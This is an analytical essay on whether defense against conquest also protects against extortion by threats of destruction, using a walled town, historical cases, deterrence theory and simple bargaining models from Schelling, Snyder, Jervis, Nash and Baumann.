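# When conquest does not pay but threats do: defense against seizure and defense against destruction

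## Seizing, destroying and threatening

A defense that stops an attacker from seizing something may not stop him from destroying it. A town might have walls that no army can storm but grow its wheat outside them. A general who tried to take the town would lose more in the attempt than the town is worth to him. A raider with twenty horsemen and some torches could burn the wheat in an afternoon. Burning it would gain him nothing, but he could come a week before the harvest and demand a tenth of the wheat in exchange for leaving the rest alone. The townspeople, who could safely ignore the general, might well agree.

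Strategists have long asked whether conquest benefits the conqueror. Whether threats benefit those who make them, and whether agents that habitually threaten others prosper, is a separate question, because extortion can be profitable even in a world safe from conquerors. Game theory and evolutionary theory bear on this question as much as strategy does.

The town is imaginary, but there are similar historical cases. The American economist Thomas Schelling retells two in "The Diplomacy of Violence," the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book that shaped the modern study of threats. In the first, Athenian exiles and their Spartan allies besieged Hippias, tyrant of Athens, on the Acropolis. His position was strong, he had ample food and drink, and Herodotus thought the besiegers would soon have gone home. But the besiegers then caught the children whom the defenders were sending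 out of the country for safety. To get them back, the defenders agreed to leave Attica within five days. In the second case, described by Xenophon, a commander he served under burned villages to the ground and sent prisoners into the hills to tell the people there to come down and submit or lose their own villages and crops.

### Brute force and coercion

*Conquest*, or *seizure*, means taking and holding what someone else has, whether or not they consent. *Destruction* means ruining what someone else has without gaining it. *Coercion* means getting someone to act by threatening a harm that they can avoid by complying. *Extortion* is coercion that demands a concession from someone who has not attacked or wronged the threatener. The raider at the gate is an extortionist. A town that threatens to hang any raider it catches is coercing raiders but not extorting anything from them.

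Schelling calls plain taking and plain resisting "brute force" and contrasts it with coercion. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength, whatever the enemy wants, while coercion works on the enemy's wants and fears. Opposing strengths can cancel each other, as when a wall is thick enough to stop a battering ram, but the harm each side does to the other does not cancel. Townspeople who can burn a raider's barns may deter him, but burning the barns does not save their wheat if he sets fire to it. Two sides may each be able to hurt the other terribly, even though they cannot both conquer each other.

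Seizing and threatening differ mainly in who decides the outcome. Unlike brute force, which succeeds through use, a threat succeeds best when nobody has to carry it out. A raider gains no food by burning a field, so he profits only if the townspeople choose to give in. They must expect the fire, know what he wants, and believe that complying will prevent it. If they think he will burn the wheat anyway, they have no reason to comply. *The Diplomacy of Violence* states that "the power to hurt is bargaining power," and a bargain needs terms that both sides prefer to the alternative. The demand must therefore harm the townspeople less than the fire would, and the raider must want what he demands more than the pleasure of watching the place burn.

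Threats depend on the victim's compliance, which is a weakness, but it also lets them achieve things that force alone cannot. Force can expel, confine or kill, but it cannot make a man walk to jail. Schelling gives the example of a police officer who uses a hold to threaten a prisoner with pain until he walks. Similarly, a raider who could never carry off a town's grain under fire from the walls can make the townspeople load it onto his carts by threatening them.

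An onlooker cannot always tell from the act alone whether it is brute force or coercion. Schelling observes that American troops who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them were using brute force, while troops who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave were practicing coercion, though the suffering might look much the same. What a threat can achieve also depends on who on the other side makes the decision and what that person stands to lose. The bombing of London in 1940 was meant to terrify Londoners, but Churchill's government saw a few casualties as a cause of inefficiency, like a broken railway line, and not as a reason to change policy.

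### Denial and punishment

The town can discourage attackers by making an attack likely to fail, or by threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards even if the attack succeeds. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder called these *deterrence by denial* and *deterrence by punishment*. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) dates the terms to a 1960 essay, but Snyder had already used both in the title of a monograph published in January 1959. In the 1960 essay, deterrence by denial rests on the ability to keep the other side from getting "any gains" from the move that the defender wants to prevent.

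Snyder went on to say that a defender achieves denial with forces that can block an enemy's territorial gains, which is narrower than his broad definition. Blocking those gains denies the general everything he came for, but it doesn't affect the raider, who wants a payment that the town itself chooses to make. The wall neither protects the fields nor keeps the town from paying, so on the broad definition the town can practice denial against the raider only by guarding the fields themselves or by being a town that does not pay.

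The two kinds of deterrence also differ in how credible an attacker is likely to find them. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* draws on the 1959 monograph to compare them. Punishment threatens great damage, but the attacker finds that damage hard to estimate in advance, and the defender may well be unwilling to inflict it, especially if the attacker can hit back. Denial through resistance at the border threatens less damage, but that damage is much more likely to happen and easier to estimate. Denial also has the advantage that the same forces can still defend if deterrence fails, a point that *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) takes from Snyder. Snyder warned that there is no absolutely sharp line between the two kinds. Soldiers on a wall, for example, block an assault and also kill some of the attackers.

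Few people needed to separate safety from seizure and safety from ruin, partly because one army long provided both. An invader usually had to beat the defending troops before he could do much harm to the farms and cities behind them, though the case of Hippias was an exception. Schelling calls military victory "the price of admission" to the power to hurt. According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) makes a parallel point about weapons, that the arms that deterred an attack used to serve equally well to fight it off, until the long-range bomber and then the nuclear weapon changed this. An attacker who can reach over the army can ruin a country that he has no hope of occupying.

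### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat is meant to keep the other side from starting something. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling introduced the word *compellence* for threats meant to make someone act or give something up, because English had no settled word for them. Extortion is nearly always compellence, so extortionists face the difficulties that Schelling finds in compellence.

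Deterrent and compellent threats differ in timing. The town can post archers, announce that they will shoot anyone who enters the fields, and wait indefinitely. The raider has to set a deadline, since otherwise the town could keep delaying, and the deadline must leave the town time to comply. He also has to act first. Someone making a deterrent threat can wait until the other side crosses the line, but a compellent threat often convinces nobody until the threatener begins to carry it out. This is a problem when the harm can't be inflicted gradually. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to the throat of a captive who alone knows where the money is. The mate laughs because the captive knows that killing him would lose them the information. A raider does better to burn one strip of wheat and then repeat his demand.

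The demand is also harder to state. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. Whoever yields must also believe that yielding will settle the matter. A town that keeps its archers behind the line shows every day that it will not shoot people who stay away, whereas a raider who promises not to return for a second tenth can point only to his past conduct, and only if it has been good. If he wants payment every year, he needs hostages or a threat he can renew, such as a threat to destroy wheat, which grows back. When British aircraft bombed defiant Arab villages between the wars, the terms included a fine and hostages, apparently in part so that the British could enforce the terms later without more bombing.

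Some evidence suggests that these difficulties are real. In *Coercion Theory*, a guide for soldiers and officials, Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. That rate means little until one knows what the threat takes to make and what is lost if it fails. It is poor for a government that stakes a war on its threat, but it would be very good for a raider who risks only a morning's ride.

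### The claim about strong defense

The claim that competition stops rewarding aggressive agents where defense is strong needs testing. The reasoning is that aggressors prosper by taking what others have. If they use up more resources than they seize, they lose out while their peaceful neighbors keep what they have, and in time aggression dies out or at least stops spreading.

A world is *defense-dominant against conquest* if an attacker loses more by seizing something than it gains. The term doesn't cover what an attacker would lose by destroying things, and defenders don't always have to win. Schelling points to the fifteenth-century Swiss, who earned a reputation partly by how they lost battles, since an enemy could beat them and still regret having tried.

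The fullest setting for the claim is an argument by Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, and over thousands of years they displaced or absorbed nearly everyone else. He names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent such a future:

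- A world government could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree to refrain from them.
- Strong defensive advantage could let each community live as it likes and disregard the competition.

The third condition is at issue here. Assadi argues that a community has no need to coordinate with its competitors if it can ignore them without losing its say over the future. His precedent is the Andaman Islanders, whom farming peoples could not reach before ocean navigation improved. He also mentions, as a speculative future example, the idea that the physics of outer space may favor defenders. His claim is weaker than the one tested here. He thinks it unclear whether technology will ultimately favor defense, and he presents the three conditions as ways an evolutionary future might be avoided,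 without guaranteeing that any would suffice.

His discussion of defensive advantage does not address threats of destruction, and the problem does not appear in his examples. An island that no ship can reach, for instance, is safe from both conquest and arson. But the town cannot ignore its competitors if one of them can burn its food, and a community that hands over a tenth of every harvest is supporting a way of life that it did not choose.

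Assadi comes closest to this question when he asks how much richer a conqueror would have to be than everyone else. He suggests that a coalition with 5 percent of the world's output might have considerable leverage over one with 95 percent if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. He offers this as a reason why conquest may be hard even for the rich, but a country can also use such leverage to demand things from a neighbor. Assadi adds that a reliable shield against nuclear missiles might make world conquest easier, since its owner could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. One side's defense against destruction can therefore weaken another's defense against seizure, which may depend on the threat of destruction.

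### Dispositions and fitness

The claim that competition "rewards" aggression is about dispositions. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation, whatever its source. In an animal it may come from instinct, in a firm from a policy or pay scheme, and in a state from a doctrine or the kind of person who rises to lead it. Assadi also considers digital minds, which might copy and modify themselves easily and so evolve fast.

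A disposition is *fit* if its bearers gain in number or in share of resources over time. They may do so by having offspring, growing, absorbing others or attracting imitators. Fitness doesn't imply happiness or merit, as the hungry early farmers show. It also depends on conditions, and selection takes time. Assadi notes that when technology changes quickly, practices that suit one stage may not have time to spread before the next begins. Claims about which dispositions are fit are therefore most useful when conditions last.

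Whether threatening is profitable depends most on how the targets behave. A *yielder* hands over what is demanded. A *resister* refuses. A *retaliator* refuses and also strikes back if the threatener does harm. Among yielders, a disposition to threaten brings in steady income with little loss. Among resisters, it leads to *executed threats*, which the threatener carries out after the target refuses. Executing a threat leaves the threatener somewhat worse off and gains him nothing directly. One successful extortion therefore shows very little about the fitness of the disposition, which depends on the net return from all of an agent's threats, including the failures, compared with what the same agent would have earned by farming.

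Judging whether a world safe from conquest is also safe from extortion requires answering the following questions in order, because each answer is needed for the next.

1. What does it cost to seize what others hold, and what does it cost to ruin it? If ruin is as expensive as seizure, the wall protects the wheat too and the inquiry can stop here.
2. If ruin is cheap, how much could a threat of it extract?
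3. Will the target believe the threat, and if so, will it pay or refuse?
4. Does the resulting estimate fit the record of cases in which conquest was hopeless and destruction easy, such as disputes between nuclear powers?
5. Over many threats, do agents disposed to make them gain on agents that are not?
6. Does the targets' readiness to strike back put an end to extortion, or does extortion remain worthwhile in spite of it?
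7. Which countermeasures would make threats pay less, and would any of them make conquest easier?

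## Measuring the cost of conquest and the cost of destruction separately

The general who wants the town and the raider who wants a tenth of its wheat face different costs, so judging the town's safety takes a separate test for each. Both tests need only a few numbers, and the ones below are imaginary.

### The two tests

Suppose that everything the town holds is worth 100, in cartloads of grain or any other unit. Call this value V. A conqueror would not get all of it, because fighting wrecks buildings and people run away. The share that survives is q, here 0.5. Seizing the town costs him S, which covers both the assault and the garrison he has to leave behind. Conquest pays when

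qV > S.

With S at 150, the general spends 150 to get 50 and ends up 100 worse off. The town is defense-dominant against conquest.

The raider's test uses H, the harm the town suffers if he burns the wheat, and K, the cost to him of burning it. If H is 80 and K is 5, he does 16 units of harm for each unit of cost. This ratio measures how efficiently he can do harm, not his profit, since burning the wheat leaves him 5 poorer. H measures how much harm he can threaten. Both matter, because a boy threatening to break a window with a stone may also have a ratio of 16 to 1, but he can threaten far less harm.

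K excludes anything the town does to the raider afterwards. Retaliation needs separate treatment because it depends on a decision the town makes after the fire.

The tests share no terms. If the town doubles the strength of its wall, raising S to 300, the general's loss grows to 250, but the raider's figures stay at 80 and 5. If the town stores a reserve of grain with a neighbor and H falls to 30, the raider's ratio drops to 6, but the general's figures hardly change.

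A single change can still affect both tests, as the defeat of a protecting army once did. Fortifications can also make a country more dangerous to its neighbors. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to "feel very differently about their foreign policies" once German forts kept France out. The forts made Germany harder to conquer, and by shielding it from French retaliation they made it less risky for Germany to bully others.

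### Four combinations

Since neither result fixes the other, all four combinations are possible.

| | Destruction is expensive | Destruction is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest pays | Prussia, facing Napoleon in 1806 | Baghdad, facing the Mongols in 1258 |
| Conquest does not pay | The German fleet in harbor, facing the Royal Navy in 1914 | American cities, facing the Soviet Union in the 1960s |

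Nobody has figures for q, S and K in these cases, so their places in the table are matters of judgment. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe) describes the two cases in the top row. Napoleon invaded Prussia with 160,000 men and took Berlin 19 days later. Ruining the Prussian countryside would have taken much the same campaign, and because his armies lived off the land, it would have destroyed their own food. Prussia fits its place less well than the other cases do, because a country that is easy to conquer is usually easy to destroy as well, since a conqueror who has already won can burn what he likes.

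The Mongol ruler Hulagu Khan demanded that Baghdad submit. The Abbasid caliphate refused, and he destroyed the city. Estimates of the death toll range from hundreds of thousands to millions. The Mongols could either capture a city or destroy it, and their practice was to spare those that submitted.

The German fleet was safe from both seizure and destruction while it stayed in port. Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, said that if the German ships did not come out and fight, the British would dig them out "like rats in a hole." Submarines, mines and coastal guns made this impossible, and both navies began the war preparing to defend themselves.

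In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling gives an example of the remaining case, in which seizure is hard but destruction is easy, as with the town that has a strong wall and open fields. He wrote that nobody believed the Russians could take Hawaii, New York or Chicago, but nobody doubted that they could destroy people and buildings there.

### How nuclear retaliation came to count as defense

The standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union is also the main source of confusion about the two tests. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis published an influential analysis of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make other states less safe. He argued that the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, because states can then protect themselves without threatening others. He had to decide whether nuclear weapons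 counted as favoring offense or defense.

Jervis accepted that defense against nuclear weapons was impossible, but an attack still made no sense because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. He judged this equivalent to a world in which defense dominates. Deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one percent of its national product. Both sides could have secure retaliatory forces at the same time, so neither had to match every weapon the other built, and neither gained by striking first in a crisis.

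This was reasonable for Jervis's purpose, which was to find out whether states content with what they had could live side by side without arms races and panics. Secure retaliation helps them do that, much as strong walls would. But retaliation and walls affect the two tests differently. A wall that covered the fields would reduce H, the harm that the raider could do. Retaliation doesn't change H, but it adds to the losses an attacker can expect, whether he comes to seize or to destroy, provided that the victim does strike back.

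When neither side can protect its people, the usual labels for weapons are reversed. Jervis pointed out that missiles aimed at cities are then defensive, because their owner can credibly use them only in response to an attack. Interceptors that would shield the cities are offensive, for the same reason as the missile shield that Assadi discusses. Calling such a world "defense-dominant" may lead readers to think its cities are protected, when the argument depends on their being unprotected.

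Jervis did consider coercion. He thought the consequences of a strike on cities would be so severe that no state could credibly threaten one merely to make its rival abandon an established position. He may have been right that the rival wouldn't believe such a threat, but the cities would be no harder to destroy.

The protection that nuclear weapons give against conquest can also be lost. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay on American nuclear strategy, warns that deterrence is not automatic when both sides can deliver nuclear weapons, and that its requirements are stringent. Bressler and colleagues note that if one state could destroy all of another's forces in a surprise strike, nuclear weapons would give the attacker an extreme advantage. The discovery of a way to find submarines could therefore change overnight whether conquest pays, while leaving cities just as exposed to destruction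 as before.

### What the "offense-defense balance" measures

Writers who say that offense or defense has the advantage are usually talking about the *offense-defense balance*, which has several definitions. Some of these make it easy to overlook destruction.

The safest definitions of the offense-defense balance refer to taking territory. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses "defense dominant" to mean only that conquest is very difficult. Because conquering is almost never easier than defending, he uses "offense dominant" to mean that conquest is easier than usual. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Both definitions are about seizing territory, so they don't measure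 how hard it is to defend against destruction.

Definitions based on spending are more likely to mislead, because the result depends on what the state is trying to protect. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. He thought a superpower that wanted only to keep its retaliatory missiles safe could offset its rival's efforts for much less than the rival spent. To protect cities, however, the defender needed dozens of short-range interceptors for each new Soviet warhead, according to doc.surf's *cost exchange ratio*, a wiki-style entry and so only a rough guide. Once a single missile could carry several warheads, the ratio favored the attacker so heavily that the argument over it ended. The same two rivals, in the same years, could therefore defend their missiles cheaply but not their cities.

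Jervis also asked whether a state with a given set of forces does better to attack or to wait. This matters a great deal in a crisis, because if waiting is better, no state has to attack first out of fear. But a raider who makes a threat doesn't have to strike before someone else does, and may be happy to wait until harvest.

A more mathematical approach uses a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the forces on each side into each side's chance of winning. Bressler and colleagues count everything that shifts those chances as part of the balance, including weapons, doctrine, geography and nationalism, but not the amount of arms. Even with this broad definition, the analyst has to decide what counts as winning. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* applies the approach to ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In its simple models, increased investment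 by both sides favors offense when spending is low and defense when it is high. An invader who wins holds the ground, but an intruder who gets into a computer may copy its data or wipe it, and the chance of getting in is the same either way.

### What an offensive advantage does to the cost of war

Bressler and colleagues built a model to challenge the view that a growing offensive advantage always leaves states worse off. The model also helps to show what S consists of.

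In the model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. A war goes on until one state eliminates the other. The attacker's advantage is the ratio of defending to attacking forces at which each side has an even chance of winning. A value of 3 means the defender needs three times the attacker's forces, and a value of one third means the reverse.

The last version of the model treats a war as a series of operations, each with the same cost. An operation either settles the war or ends in stalemate, in which case another follows. The chance of stalemate is 1 divided by the attacker's advantage plus 1. When the advantage is one third, three operations in four end in stalemate, and a war takes four operations on average. At an advantage of 1 it takes two, and at 3 it takes one and a third. Easier attack therefore makes for shorter and cheaper wars. (The paper's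 combined formula for the cost of war has this fraction upside down, which would make costs rise, contrary to the paper's own argument.)

Welfare also depends on arms spending. While peace lasts, a larger offensive advantage forces both states to arm more heavily to deter each other. Once war is unavoidable, extra arms help most when neither attacker nor defender has an advantage, so spending peaks there and falls as offense grows stronger. The paper finds that these effects together give welfare a U shape. States do best when defense is very strong, worst somewhere in the middle, and somewhat better again when offense is very strong.

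Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the difference in cost. He beat Prussia with the troops he had at hand. For Russia, where distance and poor farmland favored the defender, he gathered 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. One caveat to the model is that leaders tend to overrate the offense. Austria-Hungary expected a quick war against Serbia in 1914, and Germany expected one against the Soviet Union in 1941.

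The model covers only conquest. A state can attack or refrain, but it cannot destroy something without trying to take it, so the model has no place for H or K. The model does distinguish wars that are hard to win from wars that are not worth winning, a difference the word "defense-dominant" can blur. A war's losses can be so great that even a certain victory isn't worth having. Bressler and colleagues call this the *Pyrrhic victory condition* and mention nuclear weapons as a possible cause. They can therefore say that nuclear weapons discourage conquest without saying that anyone can defend against them.

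The model also suggests that strong defense makes attempts at conquest rarer but makes the wars that do break out last longer. Longer wars destroy more of the country they are fought over. This lowers q and makes conquest even less worthwhile, but it also harms the people who live there.

### What raises and lowers each cost

Many features of a place, such as how concentrated its assets are, can raise one of the two costs while lowering the other. A town that keeps all its grain in a single granary can build a thick wall around it, but anyone who gets a torch inside can burn all of it. If the townspeople spread the grain over fifty barns, a raider might need four raids to do the damage that one used to do, which would raise K to 20 and lower his ratio to 4. But the barns are harder to guard, and a general may be able to capture them one at a time.

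Fragile things are poor prizes because conquest can ruin them, but they make good hostages. An army that shells its way into a workshop full of delicate machines may find little left to own, so q is low, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to threaten the workshop. Similarly, when a prize depends on willing workers, a population can make an occupation worthless by refusing to cooperate, as Jervis noted, but refusing doesn't stop an attacker from destroying the prize.

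Backups reduce H, as the grain stored with a neighbor did, provided that the raider can't reach them too. They have little effect on S, because a general faces the same fight to get over the wall wherever the town keeps its spare grain.

Conquest usually takes long preparation, which others can see. Napoleon spent the first half of 1812 gathering supplies and laying out supply routes for the invasion of Russia. Bad roads and empty country add to the delay. In 1903 the British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, was glad that Afghanistan had few roads and no railways, because without them Russia could not use its greater numbers against British India. Twenty horsemen or a missile can cause destruction without roads or railways, so the defender may get little warning. Warning of destruction helps only if the defender can do something useful in the time, such as bring in the harvest early or move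 people into shelters.

It also matters whether the victim can tell who did the damage. An occupier has to show himself because he means to stay and collect taxes. An arsonist can be gone before dawn, and if nobody knows who he was, nobody can punish him, so the fire costs him little more than the bare 5. An extortionist finds it harder to stay hidden because he has to tell the town what he wants and where to leave it, which gives the town a way to find him.

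Threats of destruction can change the cost of conquest. If a threat works, the city falls without a fight and S is close to zero, but a failed threat raises S because it gives the defenders every reason to fight to the death. Two years after the fall of Baghdad, Hulagu sent a similar letter to Qutuz, the Mamluk sultan. According to Bressler and colleagues, Qutuz told his troops that the only alternative to victory was a horrible death for them and their families, and they annihilated the Mongol force at Ain Jalut.

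### Scorched earth

Sometimes the defender destroys the prize. In 1812 the Russians avoided a decisive battle and wrecked the supplies in Napoleon's path. Bressler and colleagues relate that after Napoleon took Moscow, the Russians burned down much of the city and still refused to surrender. Burning food and fodder raised S because the invaders had to haul in what they could not find locally, while burning the city lowered q because it left them less to hold.

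A weak defender can use the same method. If a town's wall is so weak that seizing it costs only 30, then with q at 0.5 the general gets 50 and profits by 20. If the townspeople can ensure that only a fifth of their wealth survives, he gets 20 and loses 10. Conquest loses money whenever q is below S/V, which is 0.3 here. The town can therefore become defense-dominant against conquest without strengthening its wall, as long as the general believes that its people would burn their own homes.

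Scorched earth deters only an attacker who wants what the defenders would burn. An enemy who wants the land for his own settlers, or for its position, may invade anyway, because land survives a fire. Scorched earth also doesn't help against a raider who threatens to burn a town's wheat, because the townspeople would be carrying out his threat themselves if they burned it.

The preparations can even help an intruder who wants to destroy the grain. If barrels of oil are already stacked in the granary in case the general breaks in, the intruder doesn't have to bring his own, so K falls at the same time as q. Jervis listed nuclear land mines that seal off invasion routes among the purely defensive weapons. He was right about conquest, since nobody can occupy a country with them, but setting them off would ruin part of the country they protect.

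### Errors in measuring

The most common mistake is to use a single security score to judge both how hard a place is to conquer and how hard it is to destroy. It would be easy to make about Taiwan. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann, including cost and territorial goals, to judge what drones could do for the island's defense. They argue that drones could wear down Chinese forces, complicate their supply and make the outcome harder to predict, if Taiwan can buy enough of them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. These are good reasons to think drones would raise the cost of an invasion, but they are little help in judging whether China could wreck Taiwan's ports and power stations from a distance. That needs a separate assessment before anyone concludes that drones make Taiwan safer in general.

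A single score for a whole era is no better, because both costs depend on the attacker, the target and what the target wants to keep. Napoleon defeated Prussia within weeks in 1806, but his invasion of Russia six years later ruined him. France has long found it harder to invade Britain than Germany because of the English Channel.

An average can hide a weak point even when an analyst measures destruction separately. Suppose that a town has ten things worth protecting. Nine are well protected, and a raider would have to spend 20 on each to do 4 units of harm. The tenth is a dam above the lower fields, where he could do 44 units of harm for 2. He doesn't have to attack all ten, so he will go to the dam, where the ratio of harm to cost is 22. Across all ten, the total is 80 units of harm for a cost of 182, a ratio below one half, which makes the town look safe when it isn't.

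## Working out how much a threat can extract

A raider can do 80 units of harm for 5. How much grain he can get by threatening that harm depends on what the townspeople expect to lose by refusing and on how often towns comply.

### The ceiling in a single encounter

Suppose first that the townspeople think only about this harvest. They expect never to see the raider again and don't care who hears how they behaved. If they pay, they lose the demand, D. If they refuse, he may burn the wheat or he may ride home. Let p be the chance that he carries out a refused threat. Refusing then costs them pH on average, so they do better to pay whenever

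D < pH.

If p is 0.25 and H is 80, the threat can extract at most 20, so a demand of 25 should fail. Meeting a demand of 15 leaves the town 5 better off, on average, than refusing would.

Neither the strength of the wall nor K directly affects this ceiling, though a raider who finds burning expensive is less likely to do it. The ceiling is far below the harm of 80 because the raider carries out only one in four refused threats. If the townspeople were certain he would burn the wheat, they would pay up to 80.

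The rule also assumes that the raider spares a town that pays. Suppose instead that one time in ten he takes the grain and burns the field anyway. A town that pays then loses D plus 8 on average, so the most he can get drops from 20 to 12, and the town refuses his demand of 15. He therefore needs a reputation for sparing those who pay as well as for burning the fields of those who refuse.

### What the threatener earns on average

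Not every town will pay 15, even though 15 is below the ceiling. A town that thinks the chance of a fire is only 0.15 has a ceiling of 12. Another may refuse because it expects payment to attract more raiders. Let y be the share of targets that yield, here 0.6, and let m be the cost of making the threat, here 1 for the ride out and the horses' feed. The threatener's average gain is

yD − (1 − y)pK − m.

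In the base case this is 9 − 0.5 − 1, or 7.5. The general would lose 100 on the same town.

The raider does well because failed threats cost him little. Over ten threats, six towns pay him 15 each, for a total of 90. Four refuse, and he burns the wheat of one of them, which costs him 5. The ten rides cost another 10, leaving him with 75. At the 35 percent success rate that Downes found for compellence, he would still gain about 3.4 per threat, and he would break even if about 14 percent of towns paid.

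The towns lose much more than the raider gains. Over the same ten threats, they hand over 90 and lose 80 in the one fire, a total of 170. The raider keeps 75 of this, and the other 95 is burned wheat and his expenses. Extortion here is only partly a transfer, since more than half of what the towns lose benefits nobody.

A larger demand can reduce the raider's average gain. If he demanded 19, just under the ceiling, some towns that would have paid 15 might risk refusing. If the share of towns that yield fell to 0.4, his average gain would fall to 5.85.

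### A negotiated price

So far the raider has named a price and the town could only accept or refuse it. Real towns haggle, and they may have threats of their own. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the American mathematician John Nash extended his earlier theory of bargaining to include threats and worked out what the two sides would settle on. In his model, each side first binds itself to a threat it will carry out if they cannot agree, and then they negotiate.

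Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, derives the settlement in two ways. One starts from axioms, general properties that any reasonable solution should have, and shows that only one settlement satisfies them. The other models the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts alone.

When the parties can pay each other in something that both value equally, each gets what it would have left if the talks failed, plus half of what the two of them save by agreeing. Suppose the raider and the town hold 100 each and only the raider can make a threat. If the talks fail, he burns the wheat, which leaves him with 95 and the town with 20. Together they would have 115 instead of 200, so agreement saves 85. Half of that is 42.5, which brings the raider to 137.5 and the town to 62.5. The town therefore pays him 37.5 not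 to burn the wheat.

In general the payment is (H − K)/2. Here the town would pay up to 80 to avoid the fire, and the raider, having committed himself to the threat, would pay up to 5 to avoid lighting it. Any payment from the town between −5 (the raider pays the town 5) and 80 therefore suits both of them, and the midpoint is 37.5.

When both sides hold the same threat, failing to agree leaves each with 15, a loss of 85. Agreeing saves them 170 in total, and splitting that equally brings each back to 100, so neither gives the other any grain.

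The payment depends on the difference between H and K, not on their ratio. A threat with an H of 60 and a K of 1 would move the settlement by only 29.5, although its ratio of 60 is far above the raider's 16.

All this assumes that threats are binding. Once the town has refused, the raider gains nothing by burning the wheat, so he may well decide not to. In Nash's model, he has committed himself in advance to burning it and the town knows this, so p is 1. In the base case p is only 0.25, which is one reason the two calculations give different figures. The other reason is who sets the price. A raider who can make a single final demand can take everything up to the ceiling, while Nash's bargainers split the difference. Changing one assumption at a time gives four figures for the most the town would pay or the price it would agree to.

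| | Fire follows one refusal in four | Fire follows every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The raider makes a final demand | 20 | 80 |
| The two sides split the difference | 9.4 | 37.5 |

The demand of 15 lies between the two figures in the first column, which fits a raider who can't fully commit himself but has more say over the price than the town does. The ability to commit matters more than control over the price, because it quadruples what he can get, while control roughly doubles it.

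Nash's bargainers also know each other's threats and always reach a deal, so the model cannot account for the one town in ten whose wheat burns in the base case. Its figure is best treated as the amount a perfectly binding threat would extract when both parties are well informed, and few real threateners can bind themselves so well.

This arithmetic doesn't distinguish extortion from a sale, because a buyer and a seller also divide what they would lose by failing to agree. The early meaning of "blackmail" shows how close the two can be. According to Hardin's *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, the word once meant the tribute that English people along the border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. A chieftain who protected them from other marauders was selling a service, while one who took payment not to raid them himself was an extortionist. The payer was better off paying in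 both cases, but an ordinary seller leaves people who refuse as they were, whereas an extortionist first creates a worse alternative and then charges for avoiding it.

### Alice, Bob and two buttons

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing suffering on a very large scale, uses an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios* to show what happens when the target can hit back. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and every dollar matters equally to both of them. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

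Carrying out her threat would do $20 of harm for each dollar it costs her. If Bob ignores the future, he is better off paying when he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will press. Her demand is modest by Nash's standard, since a binding threat of this size would move the settlement by $4,750.

Now suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, pressing hers in effect costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. (Bob can go into debt.) The ratio of harm to cost falls from 20 to 4.4.

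Like any retaliation, Bob's button helps him only by changing what Alice can expect. Suppose she makes the same demand of many people like Bob, six in ten pay, and she always presses her button when someone refuses. If her victims have no buttons, then averaged over all her threats, she makes $600 from payments and loses $200 from refusals, for a net gain of $400 per threat. If they all have buttons and use them, the average loss from refusals rises to $1,000, and she loses $400 per threat overall.

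In Nash's model, Bob's button helps him much less, reducing the shift in the settlement only from $4,750 to $4,250. Nobody refuses in that model, so Alice never has to press her button and take the larger loss. A counterthreat therefore helps most where some targets refuse and threateners sometimes have to act.

Baumann gives three rough conditions and thinks that extortion works well only if all of them hold to a sufficient extent:

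- The threatener can gain a lot compared with what he can lose.
- The target can gain little by refusing compared with what it can lose.
- The threat harms the target much more than it harms the threatener.

The base case meets all three conditions. The raider can gain 15 and lose 5. If the town refuses to pay, it saves 15 if he is bluffing, but if he isn't, it ends up 65 worse off than if it had paid. The fire does 16 units of harm for each unit he loses by setting it. Bob's button weakens Alice's position mainly on the first condition, because her possible gain falls from twice her possible loss to two fifths of it.

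The second condition is the ceiling in another form. D is below pH exactly when D/(H − D) is below p/(1 − p), the odds that the threatener carries out the threat if refused. For the town, 15/65 is about 0.23 and the odds are one in three, so the town pays. The first two conditions also limit each other. If the raider raised his demand to 60, he could gain twelve times what he could lose. But by refusing, the town would save 60 if he was bluffing and lose only 20 more if he wasn't, so it would pay only if it thought the chance of a fire was above three in four.

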